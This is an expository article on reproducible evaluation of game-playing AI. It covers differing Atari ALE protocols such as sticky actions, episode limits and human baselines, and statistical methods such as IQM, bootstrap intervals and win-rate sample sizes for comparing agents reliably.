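# Reproducible and transparent evaluation of game-playing AI: the case for standard testbeds

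## Games as tests of AI, and what reproducible means here

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence with games since its first years. In 1950, Alan Turing considered chess an important subject for computer science, and Arthur Samuel later built a checkers program that improved through play. Developers now test large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, on chess, poker, Pokémon and puzzle games, and publish the scores as evidence of what the models can do. Many of these scores are impossible to compare because the software, the rules and the number of attempts differ between tests.

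In an invented example, two laboratories test their models on the same maze game. The first reports 4,200 points and the second 3,100. The first laboratory gave its model a written list of the objects in each room, let it keep notes, paused the game while it thought, and published the best of five attempts. The second gave its model screenshots and no stored notes, kept the game running while it thought, and published the average of three attempts. We can't tell from the scores whether the first model is better or whether the second would have won under the first laboratory's conditions.

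### The parts of a game test

A model is the trained AI system, for example a large language model that a researcher uses through its developer's API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). It takes in text or images and produces an answer, but it cannot press a button by itself. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its memory, offers it tools and passes on its actions. An agent is a model together with its harness, and the agent plays the game. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. So does *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, though it also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that assigns tasks and grades the results.

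A testbed is a shared game environment, or set of environments, with an interface that different agents can use. The interface is the agreed way a game provides observations and accepts actions, including any time limit. A benchmark is a testbed with fixed tasks, a scoring rule and a procedure for running the tasks. These additions distinguish it from a one-off milestone, such as a first win over a champion, and from a competition among entrants.

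A run is one complete attempt at a game or benchmark. Repeated runs differ because games and models both involve chance. A game draws its chance events from a random number generator, and reusing the seed, the number that starts the generator, can reproduce the same events. A baseline is a reference performance for judging a score, such as that of a random player or a group of tested humans. A score of 4,200 points in the maze would look poor if random button presses earned 3,900. Contamination is the presence of a test's games, solutions or close imitations in a model's training data. A model trained on a walkthrough of the maze has much less to work out.

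### Three demands under one word

People who call a result reproducible may mean that rerunning the same test gives the same result, that a new team with a new setup reaches the same conclusion, or that the original team has published enough for outsiders to check its work.

The terms for these demands are used inconsistently, so it is safer to say which demand is meant than to rely on the word. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results hold up, swapped two of its definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). It now uses "reproduced" when a different team gets the result with the same setup, and "replicated" when that team uses a different setup. Before 2020 it used the words the other way round. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar,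 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions and interpretations that found no agreed definition, and a conference survey in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

The demands also differ in how much they establish. Suppose the first laboratory's harness has a bug that reveals the maze's exit. Anyone who reruns the same code will reproduce the bug along with the score of about 4,200 points. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) note in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but that result may still be wrong. A team that writes its own harness and still finds the first model ahead has stronger evidence about the models. Both kinds of check require the test's details to be published, since outsiders otherwise can't rerun the test or deliberately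 vary it.

Current practice falls short most plainly in disclosure. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports of nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark, with scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not say whether the scores were comparable. The reports used different harnesses, and the version label on the official one had changed in the meantime. They then scored twelve benchmark papers for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and four ordinary question sets averaged 0.66. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but some gaps are clear without fine judgement. For example, none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. In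 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Why a game is harder to repeat than a question set

Each action in a game changes what the agent sees next, whereas a wrong answer in a question set doesn't change the next question. If an agent turns left in one run of a maze and finds a key, but turns right in another and meets a guard, the two runs no longer contain the same problems, and every later choice can make them differ more.

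Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in coding agents, which act and observe in the same kind of loop. They ran one model twice on the same task at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word) and so produce identical text. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. They diverged at token 94, where one began a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

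The setting does not guarantee identical text, because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers process many requests together. It does delay the first difference between runs. For one model, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens. The effect on scores can be large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Fixing the game's seed would not solve this, because the seed controls the game's randomness and not the model's output. Once two agents act differently, even the same seed may produce different events.

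Chance aside, the people who set up a test make many choices that move the score:

- Game version. An update or a regional edition can change maps, prices or exploitable bugs.
- Chance events. Cards, dice, starting positions and enemy movements may favour one run over another.
- Observation format. A screenshot tests a model's eyesight along with its play, while a text description or values read from the game's memory spare it that work.
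- Action format. An agent may have to press single buttons, or it may issue a command such as "go to the door" and leave the route to the harness.
- Time limit. A paused game waits for a slow model and a running game does not.
- Memory. The harness may keep the whole history, a page of notes or only the last few screens.
- Tools. A calculator, a map or a route-finder does part of the playing.
- Prompts. Instructions may contain strategy advice, and even their language matters. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that three small models played abstract games best in English, on average, and that Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages, although the boards, cards and legal moves stayed the same.
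- Model version. Developers sometimes attach an existing model name to a new model without notice, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi want every report to give the date of its runs.
- Retries. One team may allow restarts after a loss and report the best attempt, where another reports the average.
- Opponent. Beating a player who moves at random is a different achievement from beating a strong chess program.

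Researchers can partly measure how much these choices matter compared with the model itself. Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied five things in every combination: the information it received, its use of reasoning, the instruction to check its answer, the time allowed and the model. Information had the largest effect, ahead of time and model size. The three models were different sizes from one family, so the model might well have mattered more in a wider selection. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. If the effect of one choice depends on the others, we can't correct the first laboratory's 4,200 points afterwards by subtracting a fixed "harness bonus".

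### The case for games

Given all this, a question set might seem the better instrument. The fullest early case for games comes from Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. They wanted a practical test of general intelligence, and they started from a formal definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which the intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi).$$

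Here E is a set of environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The agent's score is the sum of V over all environments in E, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No one can compute this score, because no general method finds the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues proposed replacing K with a computable measure of complexity, limiting the agent's time, and sampling the environments from games. For this purpose they defined a game as a formal system with rules and measurable outcomes, where outcomes differ in value and an agent's actions can affect which one occurs.

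The reasons given for testing AI on games are mostly practical. The rules of Go can be stated unambiguously in a few lines, yet the game is very deep. Most games have a score that distinguishes between weak players as well as between strong ones. People understand games and can judge an agent by playing against it. There are games for a wide range of mental skills, from perception and navigation to planning and cooperation. Games are also cheap and fast to run. One competition used a version of Super Mario Bros that ran a couple of hundred games per second. Speed and low cost are weaker arguments when the player is a language model, because the game may run fast but the model is slow and costs money at every move. Other reasons, such as games being fun and funding being easy to find, explain why researchers might choose this work but don't affect how well games measure AI.

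Schaul and colleagues also saw that the details of a test can distort its results. They scored agents on the average reward per completed game, because a "hyperactive" agent that acted very fast and at random would collect a large total over unlimited attempts. They preferred a game that keeps running while the agent thinks, because pausing it would hide how slow the agent is. When time allows only a few games, they wanted the agents being compared to play the same ones, so that the luck of the selection would not favour either.

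The alternatives to games as tests of AI changed with language models. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) compare three methods. Reference-based tests have a fixed answer key. In preference-based tests, people enter their own questions on a website, see answers from several models and vote for the one they like best. The third method has models play dialogue games, as in the team's own software, clembench. In its version of Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words and another player guesses it. A model plays both parts, while a program called the Game Master explains the rules to each player and carries messages between them.

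| | Fixed answer key | Preference votes | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | yes | no | yes |
| Replicability | yes | no | yes, to a degree |
| Exchanges per test | one | one or more | one or more |
| Danger of leakage into training data | high | low | low |
| Cost of testing a model | fixed | open-ended | fixed |

Researchers can control a game-based test by varying its parts separately. Schlangen and colleagues distinguish the game (such as Taboo), the prompts that explain it to a model, and the instance (in Taboo, one target word with its forbidden words), so a researcher can keep the instances and change the prompts, or the reverse. The running time is also predictable. Their set of 14 text games had 817 instances, and a model with 70 billion parameters took about six hours to play them all on two graphics processors, or roughly 26 seconds per instance. Rule-based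 scores also avoid a further weakness of voting. *Game Arena* (2026) points out that human and AI judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

The claim that games carry a low risk of leakage needs the most care. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* that training data is unlikely to cover the vast number of ways a multi-turn conversation can go. That argument holds for a dialogue game with fresh instances, which clembench can generate. It is much weaker for a famous commercial game with one fixed map and many published walkthroughs.

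### Whether skill at a game carries over

Critics of game tests object that skill at a game need not carry over to anything else. Schaul and colleagues concede in their 2011 paper that chess is a strong example. Researchers once expected serious progress in chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, and Schaul and colleagues' verdict on that hope is "well, no". After the chess computer Deep Blue beat the former world champion Garry Kasparov, most commentators concluded that search and a large database had been enough. Schaul and colleagues answer that a test should draw on many different games. They argue that an agent that played both Go and poker well would be more general than any that existed at the time.

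Newer evidence suggests that models' skill at some card games carries over to others, though somewhat less well when the games are less alike. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on 50 computer-generated betting games and used the results to predict their strength on ten new games from the same generator. The predicted and observed strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. These results don't measure the models' ability to do other work, such as running a warehouse or reviewing a contract.

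Momentè and colleagues add that it is hard to say which abilities a game score reflects. In their study, games revealed larger differences between models than question sets did. Two large models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, did about equally well on the question sets but very differently on several dialogue games. The score alone does not explain that difference, and the researchers advise pairing games with controlled tests of single abilities such as working memory.

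The best reply to the critics is to claim only that a game can show which model plays it better. An experimenter can hold the rules, seeds, opponent and harness constant and change only the model. If one model then scores higher over enough runs, it is the better player of that game under those conditions, whether or not the skill is useful for anything else.

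## Atari: one shared emulator, scores that could not be compared

During the 2010s, hundreds of papers on game-playing AI used the same testbed, a collection of Atari games. Readers often could not compare the scores because each research group chose its own rules for running the testbed.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the testbed in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE). They wanted to test general competence, the ability of one learning program to cope with dozens of games without special preparation for each. ALE runs the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A researcher's program sends a joystick action, and ALE returns the screen, the points just earned and a signal when the game is over. The joystick and its single button allow 18 actions. The emulator can run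 up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's own speed.

The team chose Atari because the games vary widely, challenge people and come from designers with no stake in AI research, so no researcher could shape the tasks to suit an algorithm. They proposed that researchers tune a method on five games and then test it, ideally only once, on 50 others picked at random. One early method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and far worse on the unseen ones.

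Researchers mainly use ALE to study reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that lead to reward. In Atari games, the reward is usually the change in the score. Researchers call one playthrough an episode, and an agent may play thousands of them in training.

Most researchers use ALE through another layer of software. OpenAI's Gym and its maintained successor, Gymnasium, give many different environments the same few commands. The command `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. The command `step` passes an action to the game and returns the next observation, the reward, some extra information and two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The first signal means that the game itself has ended, and the second means that a time limit has cut it short. An agent written for these commands can play any of the games. But the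 commands standardize only how the agent and the game exchange data, not which actions the agent may use, when an episode ends or how long it may last.

### The rules that differed

ALE drew much more attention after 2015, when DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned from screen images to play a large fraction of the games at a human level. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), co-written by three of ALE's creators, reviewed how researchers were using it. Training on all the games took a lot of computation, so researchers often copied rivals' published scores, which had been obtained under different rules, instead of rerunning the methods.

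The groups disagreed about when an episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives. The original ALE tests ended an episode at game over, but DQN's designers ended each training episode when the agent lost a life. With this rule, the agent learns directly that losing a life is bad, instead of having to work it out from the score. Machado and colleagues recommended using only the game-over signal, because the lives counter is game-specific knowledge and earlier work had found that ending episodes early could hurt an agent's performance.

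The set of actions an agent is given can also reveal knowledge about the game. ALE can offer all 18 joystick actions or only those that have an effect in the current game. In the shooting game Phoenix, only eight have an effect, so an agent given the smaller set wastes less time on useless actions. The protocol of Machado and colleagues offers all 18 in every game.

With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action once every few frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The original tests used five frames per choice and DQN used four, which at 60 frames a second gives 12 and 15 decisions a second. Frame skipping also makes "steps" an ambiguous measure of training, because a step can mean a frame or a decision. A budget of 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, contains 40 million decisions at five frames per choice and 50 million at four. Machado and colleagues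 want researchers to count every frame, including the skipped ones.

The original ALE tests had measured training in episodes, 5,000 per game. That favours agents that learn early, because in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more practice from each episode. Training every agent for the same number of frames removes this advantage.

Researchers also measured scores at different stages of training. Some trained an agent, switched learning off and then tested it. DQN's designers tested the agent at intervals during training and reported the best version's score. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and reporting only that score hides any later collapse. For example, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, an older learning method with hand-designed image features, averaged about 15,600 points in Centipede after 100 million frames but about 1,190 after 200 million. Machado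 and colleagues instead propose reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so that readers can see a collapse and compare agents trained on fewer frames.

Finally, some groups had tuned their methods on the whole set of games, or separately for each game, which left no unseen games for testing. Machado and colleagues asked researchers to return to tuning on one set of games and testing on another.

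### A memorised sequence of button presses

An Atari game in the original ALE always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without learning to respond to the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each earned. Because nothing in the game is random, one attempt shows exactly how many points a sequence earns. The Brute then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserts a random action, and keeps the change if the score improves. It does not need to recognise enemies or walls. In an earlier test under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

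DQN's designers had tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode. This changes the starting position, but everything afterwards remains predictable, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. Gym held each action for a random number of frames, so an agent could not react to anything that happened during those frames. Another option was to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in a game such as Q\*bert, a single random action can make the agent hop off the pyramid and lose a life.

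### Sticky actions

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every frame there is a fixed probability, written ς, that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the action it executed last. If the agent chooses a at time t, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

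They set ς to 0.25. For each frame, the emulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and repeats the last executed action if the number is below 0.25. In the invented sequence below, it has just executed "left".

| Frame | Agent chooses | Random number | Emulator executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.10 | left |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | fire | 0.20 | right |
| 4 | fire | 0.05 | right |
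| 5 | nothing | 0.55 | nothing |
| 6 | left | 0.90 | left |

The move to the right starts one frame late. The shot never happens, because the agent switches to another action in frame 5, before the emulator has carried out the shot. An agent that detects it is sliding towards the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert can switch actions in the same way, which it could not do if every action were simply delayed.

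If an agent keeps requesting the same new action, the probability that the action starts exactly k frames late is ς<sup>k</sup>(1 − ς). With ς = 0.25, it starts at once 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. A player who watches the screen can easily adjust to these delays, but a memorised sequence can't. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%.

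Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning methods for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions. The table lists the average scores, first without sticky actions and then with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
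| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but finished last in every game with them. The researchers concluded that only the Brute's scores fell substantially. This slightly understates the effect on other agents, since Sarsa(λ) lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Sticky actions make some games harder even for agents that don't exploit determinism, so scores obtained with them should not be compared with scores obtained without them.

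### Time limits and world records

Papers still differed in how long they let an episode run, since the 2017 protocol stopped every episode after five minutes of play while many other papers allowed 30. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) examined this difference in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* A good agent never dies in an easy game such as Atlantis, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed and is about six times higher after 30 minutes than after five. With a 30-minute limit, several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them had run out of time.

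SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning) keeps sticky actions at 0.25, all 18 actions and the ban on using the lives counter. It lets an episode run for up to 100 hours, and ends it early only if the agent has gone five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule was needed because an emulator bug sometimes froze Battle Zone, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. In Asterix, the emulator also subtracted a million points from an agent's score when it reached a million, so a weaker agent could appear better than one that played almost perfectly.

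Their second change concerned the human baseline. Researchers usually convert an Atari score to a percentage:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random player}}{\text{human} - \text{random player}}.$$

The result depends heavily on who the human is. In the original ALE tests, a beginner averaged 156 points in Seaquest, random play averaged 108 and one learning agent averaged 665. By this formula, the agent reached 1,160% of human performance. Bellemare and colleagues had warned that their human scores were not meant as accurate benchmarks. In Asterix, the beginner scored less than a program that repeated a single joystick action.

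The human baseline that later became standard came from the DQN paper. *CALE* (2024), which adds continuous joystick movements to ALE, describes it as the average performance of a single human expert. Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's performance, and they replaced it with the world record for each of 58 games. On the old scale, where the baseline is 100%, the median world record was 4,400%.

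They then applied the new baseline to Rainbow, a leading agent that combined DQN with six improvements.

| Rainbow's scores after 200 million frames | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores, usual human baseline | about 200% | about 800% |
| Published scores, world records | 4.20% | 24.10% |
| New training under the 2017 rules, 30-minute limit, world records | 2.61% | 17.09% |
| New training under SABER, world records | 2.83% | 24.54% |

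The first two rows use the same published results and differ only in the baseline. Against one, Rainbow looked twice as good as a human on the median game. Against the other, it was about 4% of the way from random play to the best human play, and it beat the record in two games. The stricter training rules then lowered the median by another 1.59 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN under equal conditions.

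This last comparison is weaker than the first. Toromanoff and colleagues used their own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on most games, so part of the drop may come from their code or from chance. World records are also a very demanding standard. A record is the best score anyone has registered, often after hours of play, whereas the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. An agent can fall far short of the record and still play better than most people. Still, the evidence rules out calling Rainbow "superhuman" without specifying which human players it is being compared with. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same objection to a later claim of superhuman play on all 57 standard games, and argued for using world records as the standard.

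### What became of the recommendations

The Farama Foundation maintains both ALE and Gymnasium. Its current recommended settings, called v5, adopt part of the advice.

| | Machado and colleagues | SABER | ALE v5 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeating the last action | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Actions offered | all 18 | all 18 | those that have an effect |
| Frames per decision | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Losing a life ends the episode | no | no | no |
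| Time limit | 5 minutes | 100 hours | 30 minutes |

The v5 settings originally followed the 2017 protocol more closely, with five frames per decision and all 18 actions. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), the maintainers reversed both choices in February 2022 to match "the post-DQN literature". By then most published scores used the settings they switched to, so a researcher who followed the 2017 recommendation would have had fewer scores to compare with.

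The old rules, without sticky actions, also remain available as NoFrameskip-v4, which the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page describes as the most popular version. EnvPool, a separate package for running many games at once, also leaves sticky actions off by default. Two papers can therefore both report a score for Breakout even though only one of the agents played a predictable game.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found further differences between popular libraries. By default, losing a life ends an episode in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL but not in Gymnasium or Dopamine. In his experiments with DQN, this setting and the choice of action set could each greatly affect the scores. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a related practice, in which the agent is told when it loses a life but the episode continues, and concluded that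 the results cannot validly be compared with others.

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers follow the 2017 protocol, and individual papers vary widely. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) says that most research with sticky actions still uses the reduced action set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explicitly follows the guidelines and sets the sticky-action probability to 0.25. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) ends training episodes when the agent loses a life and calls this the "standard Atari convention", although Machado and colleagues advised against it in 2017.

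Settings can also combine by accident. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the agent made a decision only once every 16 frames, because v5 already had a frame skip of four and added software multiplied it by four. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting in all its runs, so its own comparisons remain fair, but its scores are not directly comparable with those of agents that act every four frames.

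Tests of language models have started to change the rules again. In *AtariBench* (2026), models that read both images and text play the games for a fixed period instead of until game over. The paper found that the wording of a prompt could change a model's strategy, and with it the length of the game, so a score taken at game over partly measured the prompt.

### The same algorithm in different code

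Researchers who report using the same algorithm and the same games may still be running different tests. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five public versions of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They gave all five the same settings and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari games. Three versions beat the usual human baseline in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%.

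The three better versions still differed significantly in nine games. The researchers traced part of this to the time limit. Baselines, the original PPO code, used the old Gym, which allowed episodes longer than 30 minutes, while the other two used Gymnasium, which stopped them at 30. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2,088,000 points with the longer episodes and 848,000 under the 30-minute limit. The other versions scored 881,000 and 946,000.

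This probably also explains PPO's published Atlantis score of 2,311,815. In 2019 Toromanoff and colleagues called that score almost certainly wrong because no agent could earn that much in 30 minutes, but the original code most likely let games run longer.

Equalising the limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. Differences remained in the other six, and Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause. They also identified 23 research papers that treated different versions of an algorithm as interchangeable.

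Some newer software replaces the emulator. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites Atari games to run fast on graphics processors. Its designers aim for learning behaviour similar to ALE's and final scores of the same order of magnitude, not an exact reproduction of the console. That is enough to test an idea quickly, but a 20% difference between a JAXtari score and an ALE score does not show which agent plays better.

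## How many runs a score needs

Two researchers who use the same emulator, action set and time limit can still get different scores from the same algorithm by chance. The larger these chance differences are, the more runs a comparison needs.

### One algorithm, two results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For learning algorithms like this one, a run includes training the agent from scratch. Only the random seed differed between runs. The researchers split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, which gave two learning curves, or plots of reward against training time, that lay far apart. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large should be very rare if only chance separates two groups. A reader who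 saw the curves without labels would probably take them for two different algorithms.

The p-value probably overstates the case. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper's main text does not explain how Henderson and colleagues chose theirs. If they picked a division with a large gap, the result shows what can happen by bad luck rather than what usually happens. Still, luck could easily have affected published results, since Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for researchers to average fewer than five runs or to report only the best few of a larger number.

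Even a large difference in averages may be due to chance. On another simulated robot, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 44% more reward than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from 81% less to 112% more.

### A hundred runs of Atari 100k

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the same problem on a much larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They used Atari 100k, a 26-game version of the Atari benchmark in which an agent learns from only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five leading algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a team with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

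Some published rankings became doubtful. OTR's published score was higher than DER's, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, mainly because its designers reported the highest score reached instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published one.

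They also found that the uncertainty ranges of an algorithm called C51 and a retuned DQN overlapped heavily on the full Atari benchmark, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better than DQN. On a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a set of 16 computer-generated games, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was supposed to improve on. Overlapping ranges mean that the published runs were too few to support the ranking, but they do not prove that two algorithms are equally good.

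A reliable comparison on Atari 100k needed about 50 to 100 runs when it used the usual measure, the median score across games. Few teams can do that many. Five runs on the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Fixing the seeds would not help, because it would only show which algorithm does better with those seeds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for ways to learn more from a few runs.

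### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The table shows invented scores for one agent, as percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 110 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 700 | 1,100 | 630 |

The mean of the four averages is 190, which makes the agent look almost twice as good as the human, although nine of its 12 runs scored below human level. The median is 55, halfway between the two middle averages, 30 and 80.

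To get the interquartile mean (IQM), we pool all 12 scores, drop the lowest quarter (0, 10 and 20) and the highest quarter (110, 700 and 1,100), and average the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{30+40+50+60+70+90}{6} \approx 57.$$

If the best run in game D had scored 2,200, the mean would have jumped to 282, while the median and IQM would not have changed. If the agent had scored zero in every run of game A, the median would have stayed at 55, but the IQM would have fallen to 52. The IQM thus limits the effect of extreme scores without ignoring half the games. Agarwal and colleagues also found that it varies much less than the median when there are few runs.

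It still hides the extremes, so they also propose the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from human level when scores above 100 count as 100. In the table, the gap is 44 points. On the full Atari benchmark, this measure changed the order of some algorithms. Newer ones had better averages but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level.

### Bootstrap intervals and performance profiles

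An IQM of 57 from three runs per game is only an estimate. A bootstrap confidence interval gives its likely error by using the existing runs to imitate a repeat of the experiment:

1. For each game, draw three scores at random from that game's three, putting each one back before the next draw. Game A might give 10, 10 and 50, game B 40, 20 and 20, game C 60, 110 and 110, and game D 1,100, 90 and 90.
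2. Calculate the IQM of the 12 drawn scores. Here it is 58.
3. Repeat the draw several thousand times. Another draw might give 48.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Agarwal and colleagues checked this against 200 runs of DER. The method worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow, because three runs rarely include unusual scores.

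A performance profile shows all the scores instead of reducing them to one number. For every possible threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that scored above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } \tau}{\text{total number of runs}}.$$

In the invented table, six of the 12 runs scored above 50, three above 100 and two above 500, so the curve passes through 50%, 25% and 17% at those scores. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better by any of the measures above, but the curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, an algorithm called IQN scored more than twice human level more often than Rainbow did, but it was less likely to clear the lower thresholds.

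### Counting wins

Many game tests record only wins and losses. If an agent wins a share p of n independent games, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a program wins ten of 20 games, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, roughly 22 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

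Comparing two agents takes more games still, because both win rates are uncertain. Suppose one agent truly wins 60% of its games against some opponent and another wins 50%. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of games per agent is then

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385.$$

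| True win rates | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 |

If an agent with a 50% win rate and one with a 60% win rate each played 20 games, the weaker agent would finish ahead about one time in five. Comparing two agents takes fewer games if they play each other. If draws are impossible, about 194 games in all are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even match.

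The plus-or-minus formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. An agent that loses all of its games has a standard error of zero, as if we could be certain that it will never win. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses bootstrap intervals because of this problem, but these also fail when every game ends the same way, since resampling 25 losses can only produce 25 losses. A Wilson interval handles this case. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a test of language models on simple video games, none of the models won any of its 25 attempts at BoulderDash, and the Wilson interval for each ran from 0 to 13%. For a model that won 36% of its attempts at another game, the interval ran from 20 to 55%.

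### How much language-model agents vary

A language model is already trained when the test begins, so a run consists only of playing. Most careful measurements of how much language models' scores vary between runs come from coding and office tasks.

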